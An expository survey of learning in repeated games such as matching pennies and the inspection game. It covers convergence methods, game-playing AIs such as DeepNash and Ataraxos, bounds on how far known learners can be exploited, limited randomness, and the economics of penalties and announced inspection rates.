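At the solution for τ = 1, the matcher plays heads 46.6% of the time and the mismatcher 31.1%. A mismatcher who switched to always playing tails would limit the matcher to an average of 0.07 a round, so the matcher's exploitability is about 0.27. With τ = 0.2, the matcher plays heads 35.9% of the time and its exploitability falls to 0.05. Lowering τ reduces the error but makes the players approach the solution more slowly.

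*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves a result of this kind for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information and several moves. When both sides use the paper's method, the best strategy pair found so far approaches the equilibrium of the game with the bonus. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the latest pair is the best one or an equilibrium of the original game.

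### Moving the reference strategy

An entropy bonus is equivalent, up to a constant, to a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 50/50, but the penalty can use any other mix as its reference. This suggests removing the error by letting the players settle, making their resting point the new reference, and repeating. If the reference is an equilibrium, the players stay there, because neither can gain by moving and the penalty is already zero.

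In the lopsided game with a penalty weight of 1, the successive resting points are:

| Round | Matcher's share of heads | Mismatcher's share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 46.6% | 31.1% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 26.7% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| 4 | 30.5% | 32.7% |
| 5 | 32.0% | 34.5% |
| 6 | 33.4% | 34.4% |

The resting points spiral inwards towards one third. If payoffs are exact and both players follow the procedure from fully mixed starting strategies, the resting points converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. The penalty never has to become weak, so each round can settle quickly.

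*Magnetic mirror descent* combines the same elements in a single update. It chooses the next strategy to maximise the average payoff minus two penalties, one for distance from the reference strategy (the "magnet") and one for distance from the current strategy (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*). The second penalty controls the step size.

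### Win or learn fast

WoLF ("win or learn fast"), which Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso introduced in 2002, follows the plain gradient but varies the learning rate. A player learns slowly while winning and quickly while losing. Winning means earning more than the equilibrium strategy would earn against the opponent's current mix. In matching pennies, a player is winning if its average payoff is positive.

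Suppose the matcher is at 50% heads and the mismatcher favours heads. The matcher starts to win and moves slowly towards heads, while the losing mismatcher moves quickly back to 50/50. When the mismatcher gets there, the matcher is closer to equilibrium than it would be if both learned at the same speed. If players learn twice as fast when losing as when winning, each quarter turn reduces the distance to equilibrium to 71% of its previous value, and a full turn reduces it to a quarter.

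Bowling and Veloso proved that if both players use WoLF with vanishingly small steps, their current strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game with two players and two actions each. This includes the inspection game, which isn't zero-sum. In matching pennies, WoLF also converges against a plain gradient learner, although each full cycle around the equilibrium then only halves the distance to it. WoLF's weakness is that a player has to know an equilibrium strategy to tell whether they are winning. The practical version instead compares the current strategy with the player's own past average, and Bowling and Veloso supported it with experiments but no proof.

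### Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if a player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. This is a very natural restriction, but no smooth rule that satisfies it can find the equilibrium in all games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that, for some games with a single equilibrium, no such rule converges both in the game itself and in all games with nearly the same payoffs.

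One of their examples is a three-player matching pennies game by James Jordan, in which each player wants to mismatch the next one round a ring. In equilibrium everyone plays 50/50. Suppose that an uncoupled rule did converge in this game and in all its slightly altered versions. Put the first player at 51% and the other two at 50%. A small change in the third player's payoffs would turn exactly this point into the equilibrium, and the first player would then have to stay at 51%. But the first player's rule takes no account of the third player's payoffs, so the first player also stays at 51% in the original game. The same argument applies to the other two. None of them has a pull of their own back towards 50%, and without one the equilibrium can't be stable. (In the matrix of derivatives the diagonal entries are all zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero and can't all have negative real parts.)

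The theorem covers deterministic rules in continuous time that vary smoothly with the current strategies. It also requires that small disturbances near the equilibrium die out exponentially. It does not cover rules that have memory or experiment at random. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled rules with both features can succeed.

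Hart and Mas-Colell's result is consistent with convergence in two-player zero-sum games, because their proof has to change one player's payoffs without changing the others'. That is impossible in a zero-sum game because each player's payoffs are the opponent's with the sign reversed, so a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell make this point themselves and list zero-sum games among the families in which uncoupled rules do converge.

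That explanation does not apply to the inspection game, where, as far as I can see, each correction escapes the theorem in a different way. Extragradient's trial step reveals how the opponent will react, which depends on the opponent's payoffs. The optimistic rule has memory. The version of WoLF with a proof needs the player's equilibrium mix, which the opponent's payoffs determine. A fixed entropy bonus is uncoupled, but the players settle away from the equilibrium.

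### Hidden information in poker and other games

A poker player who bets only on strong hands reveals them by betting, so good play includes some bluffs. The standard method for solving such games, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, keeps regret low separately in each situation a player can face, and relies on averaging the strategies over time to reach equilibrium. Poker programs built on this approach have reached superhuman play; Libratus beat four leading professionals in 2017. *Student of Games* (2021) combined the method with neural networks and search. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, its exploitability fell with more training and with more search, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play (training against copies of oneself) is not guaranteed to reduce exploitability.

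Most researchers long assumed that general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which shift probability towards actions that led to wins, were unsuitable for these games, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. Rudolph and colleagues tested this assumption by computing exact exploitability in five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million distinct situations a player can face, far more than Leduc poker.

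The comparison covered 7,000 training runs with seven algorithms. Three were general policy-gradient methods, among them magnetic mirror descent and PPO, a standard algorithm for training a single agent. The four specialised methods were R-NaD, a moving-reference method, and one each based on fictitious play, repeated best responses and counterfactual regret. Each algorithm was tried with 50 random settings per game, and the best five settings got ten fresh runs. None of the specialised methods outperformed the general ones, which performed about equally well. R-NaD and the fictitious-play method came close in some games but usually did worse.

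All three of these "general" methods, though, limit the size of each update and reward entropy, and the settings that work use a larger entropy bonus than is usual for a single agent. The experiment therefore supports regularised self-play over more elaborate methods, but it isn't evidence for the plain gradient. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games resemble each other, that they didn't try dozens of variants of the specialised families, and that exploitability seemed to be still falling for every algorithm when training stopped at 10 million steps.

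Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, got a similar method to work in a much larger game, a real-time strategy game where players see only part of the map. Their agent beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. It consistently played better with a moving average of its network's parameters than with the latest ones. This resembles the time averaging in the theory, although averaging parameters isn't the same as averaging strategies.

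### Stratego

Players have far more hidden information in Stratego than in poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. A player in Texas hold'em can have 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego has over 10³³ possible arrangements.

DeepNash, Google DeepMind's 2022 Stratego system, used R-NaD. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes the same loop as the table above. The loop adds a penalty for leaving a reference strategy, lets the players converge, and then updates the reference. According to *Stratego Master*, DeepNash won 84% of its games against human experts on the Gravon platform and ranked third there. It learned to bluff by moving weak pieces as if they were strong.

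Google DeepMind (2022) wrote that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. The theory behind R-NaD makes this plausible, but it assumes exact calculations, not a neural network trained for a limited time. Stratego is too big for anyone to compute a best response exactly, so the evidence for the claim is mostly DeepNash's wins and losses.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, the newest system. *Nature* published the work in its 1 October 2026 issue. Ataraxos trains by self-play, starting with strong regularisation and large updates and reducing both later. Sokota and colleagues explain that keeping regularisation and update size in proportion damps the cycles, which corresponds to balancing friction and drift in the small example. During a game, Ataraxos samples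 guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out its options and makes one more regularised update before choosing a move. It draws its opening arrangement at random from a network trained for that purpose.

In July 2025 Ataraxos won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, drawing four and losing one. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports that training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3–4.5 million for DeepNash at current prices.

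The design of the match is better evidence about predictability than the score. Ataraxos didn't adapt during the series, and Niemeijer knew this. He had three weeks to study its play between games and was offered $100 for each win, so he had good reason to look for any habit that an expert could spot and exploit within 20 games. But he was only one person, and a program trained for millions of games against the frozen Ataraxos might find a weakness he missed. Ataraxos's exploitability could still be well above zero.

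### Opponents who follow another rule

A learner that converges in self-play can still lose to other opponents, even ones that follow a very simple pattern. Suppose the mismatcher alternates heads and tails, and the matcher updates on each coin with the plain gradient rule and a step size of 0.05. Every head raises the matcher's probability of heads by ten percentage points and every tail lowers it by ten, so the matcher always leans towards heads just as tails comes up, and loses 0.1 a round on average. The correction in the optimistic rule, which produces convergence in self-play, increases the swings to 30 points and triples the loss to 0.3 a round. That is the same loss as against an opponent who guesses right 65% of the time.

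An opponent may also have good reason not to follow the rule. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, proves that if an uncoupled rule finds equilibrium in all finite games, not every player would want to adopt it when the others use it. A player can do better by "teaching" the learner, which means keeping to a chosen action until the learner has adapted to it. On average over all games, the teacher earns at least as much as a player who could commit first. Schipper considers only convergence to pure equilibria, so his theorem doesn't apply directly to matching pennies, where committing first to a known mix gains nothing anyway. The result is a greater concern for games such as the inspection game, where committing first can be an advantage.

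In a zero-sum game, a player that has reached equilibrium can avoid all this if it stops learning. Its fixed mixed strategy guarantees an average payoff of at least the value of the game, whatever rule the opponent follows, as long as the opponent can't predict its random draws. Ataraxos played Niemeijer this way, using an approximate equilibrium.

Freezing the inspection rate protects an inspector less well. With the payoffs used earlier, an inspector who checks 25% of the time averages zero in equilibrium, but loses 0.25 a round if the other side always complies.

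## Proofs about how far a learner can be predicted and exploited

An agent that keeps learning in a zero-sum game can earn less than the value of the game, which a fixed equilibrium mix would guarantee on average. How much less depends on its learning rule, how it draws its actions, and what the opponent knows about both.

### Random draws and deterministic rules

The guarantee for a fixed mix comes from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Let u(x, y) be a player's average payoff from mix x against the opponent's mix y. In every two-player zero-sum game

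max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y),

and both sides equal the value of the game. On the left the player reveals a mix and the opponent responds to it. On the right the opponent goes first. Because the two sides are equal, a player with the right mix loses nothing by publishing it, as long as the individual draws stay secret. In the lopsided game where the matcher wins 3 for two heads, a matcher who plays heads one third of the time averages 1/3 whatever the mismatcher does. In ordinary matching pennies, independent 50/50 draws average zero even against someone who always shows heads, so the player who can't be exploited can't exploit anyone either.

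The opposite case is a learner that picks each move by a deterministic calculation. An opponent who knows the rule and its starting point can run the same calculation one step ahead and win every round. A more complicated rule doesn't help if the opponent can still run it. Over T rounds, the learner's regret is at least T, because it loses T while the better of "always heads" and "always tails" earns at least zero, since their earnings sum to zero. Multiplicative weights avoids this because it calculates only its mix deterministically and then draws the action at random.

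A deterministic player can still look random. In Samengo and Zanette's *Competing neural networks*, two perceptrons (very simple neural networks) play matching pennies against each other. Each takes the opponent's last N moves as input and adjusts its weights after every loss. The networks can reach only a finite number of states, so play must eventually repeat, but the average period grew about fivefold with each extra input. Test runs with ten inputs suggested periods of over 100 million rounds. An opponent who only watches would never see the repetition, but one who has the current weights can compute the next move with a single weighted sum.

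### How much a no-regret learner can lose

No-regret learners lie between these extremes. In matching pennies, the best fixed action never earns less than zero in hindsight, so a learner's total loss can't exceed its regret. Good algorithms keep regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss goes to zero. Over any finite number of rounds, though, an opponent who knows the algorithm may be able to win something.

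Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, calculate how much. They call the informed opponent the *optimiser*. Against replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, they find the optimiser's best play exactly. If the learner has m actions and starts with equal scores, an optimiser who plays a fixed mix x for time T gains

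(1/η) × [ln m − ln Σ exp(−ηT uᵢ(x))],

where η is the learning rate, uᵢ(x) is the optimiser's average payoff from x against the learner's action i, and the sum runs over the learner's actions. The optimiser's gain at each moment turns out to be the rate of change of a single quantity, the logarithm in the second term. The total therefore depends only on the optimiser's average mix, not on the order of play, and no changing strategy can beat the best fixed one.

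In matching pennies, suppose the optimiser is the matcher and plays heads with probability x. The two payoffs are 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x, and the formula reduces to −ln cosh(ηT(2x − 1))/η. This is zero at x = 1/2 and negative everywhere else, because the learner reacts instantly to any bias. Even an optimiser with complete knowledge therefore can't profit from a replicator learner that starts at 50/50.

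An optimiser can gain if the learner starts with a bad habit. The general formula allows unequal starting scores, and in matching pennies a learner that starts at a probability p of heads can lose at most

−ln(2√(p(1 − p)))/η

in total. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a start at 80% heads, this comes to about 1.1. The opponent collects it over roughly 3.5 rounds' worth of time, after which the learner is back at 50/50. This changes the meaning of the success rates for cycling agents. Someone betting from the sidelines on an agent that circles between 20% and 80% heads is right in 69% of rounds indefinitely. An opponent who plays against the agent can't collect at that rate for long, because every win pushes the agent's scores back towards balance.

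In other zero-sum games, the optimiser may gain because the learner starts out playing a useless action. Suppose the learner can also decline to play and forfeit 1. If it starts by doing so a third of the time, an optimiser who plays 50/50 gains a total of ln(3/2)/η while the learner stops forfeiting, or about 2 at the same learning rate. Assos and colleagues prove that in continuous time the optimiser's gain above the value of the game never exceeds ln m/η, however long play lasts.

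Learners that update once a round are easier to exploit because they react a round late. Against multiplicative weights in matching pennies, the optimiser can alternate between tails and heads. The learner starts at 50/50, so the optimiser gains nothing on average by playing tails in the first round. With a learning rate η of 0.2, the learner then shifts to about 60/40 in favour of the side that beats tails. The optimiser plays heads, which gains 0.197 on average and makes the learner's scores equal again. Over many rounds the average gain is tanh(η)/2, or just under 0.1 a round, equivalent to guessing right 55% of the time. Assos and colleagues also prove that no discrete-time strategy can gain more than η/2 a round beyond the continuous-time optimum. That limit is 0.1 here, so alternating is close to optimal.

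The trick works in many other zero-sum games. The optimiser splits an equilibrium mix into two halves that favour different actions and plays them in turn. The trick requires only that the learner has two best responses to the equilibrium mix that earn different payoffs against some action in it.

Together the two limits cap the optimiser's total gain above the value of the game at ln m/η + ηT/2. A fast learner loses more to alternation, while a slow one takes longer to drop a bad starting mix. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, a learning rate η of about 0.012 gives the lowest cap, which is 118 in total, or 0.012 a round. With 100 rounds the lowest cap is about 12, or 0.12 a round, so low regret protects the learner much less in short encounters.

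### Swap regret and commitment

When the game is not zero-sum, the value no longer works as a benchmark, so researchers use the *commitment payoff* (or Stackelberg value) instead. This is the most the optimiser could earn by committing to an announced mix and letting the other player choose a best response, with ties broken by convention in the optimiser's favour. Under mild conditions, an optimiser can earn at least this much on average against any low-regret learner by playing the same mix in every round and letting the learner adapt.

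Against some learners the optimiser can do better still. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 result by Deng and co-authors about *mean-based* algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, which favour whichever action has earned most so far. In some games an optimiser can build up a misleading record and then profit while the learner still acts on it. In certain repeated auctions, a seller can take nearly all the gains from trade when the buyer learns this way.

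Low *swap regret* protects a learner against this. Ordinary regret compares the learner's earnings with what one fixed action would have earned. Swap regret compares them with what the learner would have earned by giving each action its own replacement in hindsight, for example "play B whenever I played A, and C whenever I played B". Deng and co-authors proved that if a learner's average swap regret goes to zero, no optimiser can earn more than the commitment payoff in the long run. Conversely, Mansour and colleagues proved that for any algorithm with a total swap regret of R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimiser earns R/2 more than the commitment payoff over the whole run. Algorithms with low swap regret exist, so a designer can choose one.

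With two actions, swap regret is at most twice ordinary regret, because replacing every tails with heads is the same as having always played heads. In matching pennies and the inspection game, any learner with guaranteed low regret therefore has the protection that low swap regret gives.

The commitment payoff may still be well above the equilibrium payoff. In the inspection game with the earlier numbers, the equilibrium gives the violator zero. Suppose a learning inspector finds out after every round what both of its actions would have earned. If the violator breaks the rule in just under 25% of rounds, inspecting is slightly unprofitable, so the inspector learns not to inspect and the violator earns almost 0.5 a round. The violator could instead comply for 300 rounds and then violate for 100. Each compliant round lowers the inspector's score for inspecting by 1 relative to not inspecting,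 and each violation raises it by 3, so the inspector starts to respond only at the end of the run of violations. The violator gains about 200 in 400 rounds, or 0.5 a round, which is no more than the steady plan earns, as the theorem requires.

An owner can also get some of the benefit of commitment through a learning agent. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that owners of no-regret agents can gain by giving their own agents false payoffs.

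### The difficulty of planning the best exploitation

Even when a learner's rule is known, finding the best way to exploit it can be impractical. The 2024 paper on anticipating learners contains a first result for opponents of fictitious play, but it concerns only the difference between winning every round and missing one. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove a much stronger result for multiplicative weights. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get close to the optimiser's best total in general games. The shortfall is proportional to the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round doesn't shrink in longer games.

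Their proof converts the version of the travelling salesman problem in which all distances are 1 or 2 into a game. Each of the optimiser's actions represents a journey between two cities, and a near-optimal plan against the learner would give a near-optimal tour, which is known to be hard to find.

This result gives little protection to a learner in matching pennies. The number of actions in the proof's games grows with the number of rounds, and Guo and Mu had already found an efficient method in 2023 for zero-sum games with two actions each. The result also applies only to finding the *best* exploitation. An optimiser can still compute the commitment strategy efficiently in any two-player game, and may find a profitable plan without finding the best one.

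### Rational players who predict each other

The optimiser in these results knows the learner's rule. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, study two players who both lack this advantage. Both are perfectly rational, so each chooses an optimal plan given a prediction of what the other will do. They are uncertain about each other's payoffs and can learn only from each other's past actions. Foster and Young prove that in some games such players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

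Matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. If both players correctly predicted each other's next move and responded to it, the matcher would make the coins match and the mismatcher would make them differ. The players avoid this contradiction only while they are indifferent between heads and tails, and small disturbances to the payoffs end that indifference. Acting on a prediction also reveals information to the opponent, who may then change its next move and make the prediction wrong.

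The published version of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* concludes that "a positive fraction of the time" the predicted probability of some action differs substantially from the true one. In a 1999 draft with the same title, Foster and Young made the stronger claim that in almost every period, some player gives a real chance to one action when the opponent is certain to take another.

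The theorem assumes that players plan optimally against their opponents, so it doesn't cover boundedly rational learners such as multiplicative-weights agents. It also rules out only *mutual* prediction from observed play. One player may still predict the other very well, and the theorem doesn't apply to an opponent who can read the agent's code.

### Random bits as a limited resource

Playing 50/50 for n rounds takes n random bits, one per round. Suppose a player has only (1 − γ)n random bits and uses them as the *seed* of a deterministic rule that produces n moves. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) show in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that an opponent who knows the rule but not the seed can gain at least γ a round.

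The opponent lists every possible seed and the moves it would produce. In each round, the opponent bets on the move that most of the remaining seeds predict, then crosses out the seeds that were wrong. If a share s of the remaining seeds predicts the favoured move, the opponent gains 2s − 1 on average and learns −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) bits about the seed. These two amounts add up to at least 1. For example, when the seeds split evenly, the opponent gains nothing on average but learns one bit. Over n rounds the opponent can learn at most (1 − γ)n bits, because the seed contains no more than that, so the opponent must win at least γn in total on average.

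For example, a player with two random bits for four rounds has four possible sequences. If each starts with a different pair of moves, the opponent breaks even on average in the first two rounds, then knows which sequence is being played and wins the last two. Choosing different sequences can't reduce the player's expected loss below 2. This bound is only a minimum, and a careless player loses much more. A player who flips a coin that lands heads 60% of the time generates 0.97 bits of randomness a round, only 0.03 fewer than with a fair coin, but loses 0.2 a round.

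*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the need for randomness to all two-player zero-sum games. In some other games, a constant number of random bits is enough for any number of rounds, because the players can follow a fixed schedule and punish anyone who departs from it. This requires an equilibrium that gives each player more than the minimum the others can force on them. In the inspection game with the earlier numbers, both players get zero in equilibrium and can't be pushed any lower, so they can't be threatened with punishment, and the number of random bits must again grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

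Listing all the seeds quickly becomes impossible in practice as seeds get longer, since a 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Over 10,000 rounds, an opponent with unlimited computing power would gain an average of at least 0.97 a round against a player using one. An opponent with realistic computing power may gain almost nothing if the player uses a *cryptographic pseudorandom generator*, an algorithm that stretches a short seed into a long sequence whose next bit no efficient program can guess noticeably better than chance.

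Such generators exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Budinich and Fortnow prove that if both players are limited to polynomial time, near-equilibria with far fewer than n random bits exist exactly when one-way functions do. Under a further assumption about hard problems, a player can manage with a number of random bits proportional to log n, provided the opponent has a fixed limit on running time and the player may compute for longer.

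Hubáček and colleagues show that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient opponent can gradually reconstruct a short seed from past moves and earn more than the value of the game. They prove only that the gain is not negligible, and how much the opponent could earn remains open.

### Programs that learn each other's sequences

A random number generator with a fixed seed is a deterministic program, so a player might be able to avoid being predicted by choosing a program at random before the game and making no random choices afterwards. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) studies this case. Each player's program receives the list of past wins and losses and returns the next move.

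If every program must finish its calculation, neither player can hide its moves from the other. Suppose the matcher knows the probabilities with which the mismatcher chooses a program, and the mismatcher's choice is on a list of 1,000 programs with a probability of 99%. The matcher copies the first program on the list and moves to the next each time it loses a round. With a probability of at least 99%, it reaches a program that agrees with the mismatcher's moves, loses no more than 1,000 rounds and wins all the others. The mismatcher can use the same method with every prediction reversed. Whatever fixed probabilities one player uses to choose a program, the other can therefore win almost every round with high probability, so the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies over programs.

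The symmetry breaks if programs may run for ever and giving no answer counts as one of the two moves. The matcher can then work through a list of *all* programs, and loses only finitely many rounds against any opponent. When it copies a program that never answers, it never answers either, and so makes the right move. The mismatcher would have to answer whenever the program it is predicting never does, but no program can always detect that another will never answer.

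These results concern the very long run. If the mismatcher's program is at position 10⁵⁰ on the list, the matcher might lose for longer than any real game lasts. Fresh coin tosses in each round would also restore the ordinary 50/50 equilibrium. A deterministic predictor, however, can be beaten from the first round, because another program can run any program that always makes a prediction and do the reverse, making every prediction wrong. Brand and Dowe call the resulting sequence a "red herring sequence".

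### What the opponent has to know

The table compares the results for matching pennies.

| Agent | What the opponent knows | Opponent's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 50/50 draws | Everything except the draws | 0 |
| Deterministic learner | Rule and current state | 1 |
| Multiplicative weights, rate 0.2, starting at 50/50 | Rule and current state, but not the draws | At most 0.1 |
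| Random seed of (1 − γ)n bits | Rule, but not the seed; unlimited computing | At least γ |
| Pseudorandom generator | Rule, but not the seed; limited computing | Close to 0, if one-way functions exist |
| Pseudorandom generator | Rule and seed | 1 |
| Program from a known finite list | The list and past wins and losses | Approaches 1 |

An opponent who knows the rule and the starting scores can usually reconstruct the agent's state. Alternating heads and tails makes a profit on average from any starting scores and at any learning rate, although the profit is small if the agent already strongly favours one side. An opponent could therefore find this strategy by trial and error, without knowing the rule or the starting scores.

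A good random number generator prevents a realistic opponent from working out the seed from past play. But keeping the seed secret hides only the individual draws, so an opponent can still exploit a lopsided mix of actions.

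## Theory of inspection: penalties and announced inspection rates

A good random number generator can make individual inspections unpredictable, but the inspector still has to choose how often to inspect. In equilibrium, the inspection rate is g/p (the violator's gain divided by the penalty) and the violation rate is k/r (the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a violation). A heavier penalty therefore reduces inspections but not violations.

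### The penalty paradox

With the earlier payoffs, the inspection and violation rates are both 25%. If the penalty doubles from 8 to 16, the inspection rate falls to 2/16 = 12.5%, but the violation rate stays at 25% because the inspector's payoffs don't depend on the penalty. Over 32 rounds, there are on average 8 violations under either penalty, but inspections fall from 8 to 4 and catches from 2 to 1.

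The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), which compares someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with a driver deciding whether to speed. The chance of rain doesn't depend on who goes out, but the police respond to how much people speed. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating the police like the weather the *Robinson Crusoe fallacy*, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island. A higher fine may well reduce speeding at first, but the police then find fewer speeders and patrol less, so drivers go back to speeding.

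Rewards for good behaviour fail in the same way. If complying earns a bonus of 1, the equilibrium inspection rate falls to 12.5% and violations stay at 25%. Tsebelis applies the argument to regulated firms, economic sanctions and the control of subordinates, and concludes that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the enforcer's payoffs. For example, raising the enforcer's reward for a catch from 4 to 8 halves the violation rate to 12.5%.

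The paradox depends on inspectors cutting back. If they keep inspecting 25% of the time after the penalty doubles, a violation loses 2 on average and everyone complies. If staffing fixes an agency's inspection rate at 20%, everyone violates when the penalty is 8 and complies when it is 16. The heavier penalty works as long as the inspectors don't adjust, which could be years if their budgets change slowly.

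Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence too weak to establish whether, or how much, penalties deter crime. As he acknowledges, this is only indirect support, since penalties could deter crime even if the evidence for it is weak. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) replied to critics with two more models, one in which neither side knows the other's payoffs and one with more than two actions. He again found that penalties change only what the police do. *Does Punishment Matter*, however, rebuilds his game from mostly British studies of criminal justice and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending, although less reliably than incentives for obeying the law.

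### Announcing the rate

A more basic objection is that the inspector may be able to commit to a rate. Suppose the inspector also loses 10 for every violation, caught or not. An inspection doesn't undo this loss, so the equilibrium rates are unchanged, but the inspector now averages −2.5 a round. Doubling the penalty doesn't improve this average, because violations stay at 25%.

If the inspector announces a rate just above 25% and is bound by it, a violation loses slightly on average, so the other side always complies. The inspector then loses only about 0.25 a round, all of it from carrying out inspections. The mathematician Michael Maschler introduced this idea of *inspector leadership* in 1966. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector uses a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probabilities others can verify. The inspected party earns zero with or without the commitment, so only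 the inspector gains from it.

A heavier penalty now helps the inspector. At a penalty of 16, an inspection rate just above 12.5% deters all violations, and the inspector loses about 0.125.

Tsebelis claims that his result also holds when the police choose first. He reasons that if they patrolled above the equilibrium rate, the public would stop violating and the police would then want to patrol less. But this assumes the police can change their minds, which commitment prevents. He is right that they would be tempted, since an inspector who could secretly skip the inspections would save 0.25 a round. An announcement alone therefore isn't enough to commit the inspector.

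### An inspector who earns money from catches

Commitment reduces violations only if the inspector wants to reduce them. The table compares the inspector who has the loss of 10 with one who has the original payoffs, which include a reward for catches but no loss from violations.

| Inspection rate | Response | Average with a loss of 10 per violation | Average without the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, no commitment | Violates 25% of the time | −2.5 | 0 |
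| Just below 25%, announced | Always violates | −9.25 | +0.75 |
| Just above 25%, announced | Always complies | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If violations cause the inspector no loss, the inspector prefers a rate just below 25%. Everyone then violates, every inspection finds a violation, and the inspector earns 3 in nearly a quarter of the rounds. Raising the rate by a fraction of a percentage point would end both the violations and this income. With these payoffs, the inspector prefers deterrence only if each violation causes the inspector a personal loss of more than 1.

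This complicates Tsebelis's advice to reward the enforcer. Doubling the reward to 8 halves violations when the inspector can't commit, but when the inspector can commit, it doubles the personal loss needed to make them prefer deterrence, from 1 to 2.

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) analyses a related problem in which the number of detected offences first rises with monitoring, then falls as monitoring deters more people from offending. Lax and strict monitoring can therefore produce the same number of detections, and neither an outside observer nor a supervisor who judges inspectors by their detections can tell which was used. The inspector prefers lax monitoring because it takes less effort, even though more people offend.

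### Foreseen draws and doubted rates

The inspector can publish the inspection rate but has to keep each draw secret. If the other player foresees every draw and violates in every uninspected round, an inspector with the loss of 10 averages about −7.75, much worse than without any commitment.

A partial leak can also hurt the inspector. Suppose an inspector announces a 30% inspection rate but never inspects two rounds in a row. Anyone who notices this can violate safely after every inspection, in 30% of rounds. The inspector then loses an average of 3 a round from violations and 0.3 from inspections, for a payoff of −3.3, again worse than the −2.5 without commitment. For complete deterrence, the probability of inspection must be above 25% on every occasion, given everything the inspected party knows, not just on average.

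The inspected party must also believe the announced rate. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026), a firm doesn't know whether its inspector is working normally or lacks the capacity to carry out many audits. Each round without an audit makes a constrained inspector more likely. Suppose a normal inspector audits 30% of the time, a constrained one audits 5% of the time, and the firm initially gives a 10% chance to the inspector being constrained. It expects an audit with probability 27.5%. After three rounds without an audit, Bayes' rule raises the chance of a constrained inspector to about 22% and lowers the expected audit rate to 24.6%. If the firm considers only the current round and gains from violating when the expected audit rate is below 25%, it now violates. This can happen even with a normal inspector, who goes three rounds without an audit 34% of the time.

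The firm in Lukyanov's model also considers future rounds, because detection ends its relationship with the inspector. He proves that after enough missed audits in a row, every firm that isn't committed to compliance still violates, even though a normal inspector is by then making the maximum effort. The run needed can be very long if the firm is patient, and an audit that finds nothing can interrupt the process by restoring some of the firm's belief in the inspector's capacity. The theorem doesn't show that such a run will occur, and it assumes that a normal inspector always audits more often than a constrained one, even when making little effort.

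### Few inspections and many periods

An inspector with a limited number of visits faces another difficulty, because the inspected party can count them. We can solve Dresher's game, which allows at most one violation, by working backwards. Suppose the game is zero-sum and the inspector has one visit to use over two periods, gaining 1 for catching a violation and losing 1 for missing one. The table gives the inspector's payoff from each choice in the first period.

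| | Comply in period 1 | Violate in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect in period 1** | −1 | +1 |
| **Save the visit** | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector uses the visit in the first period and the other side complies, a violation in the unguarded second period succeeds, which gives the payoff of −1. If the inspector saves the visit and the other side complies, the visit covers the second period and no violation follows. Let a be the probability of inspecting in the first period. The inspector's average payoff is −a against compliance and 2a − 1 against violation. These are equal when a = 1/3, so the value of the game to the inspector is −1/3. The inspected party also violates in the first period with probability 1/3.

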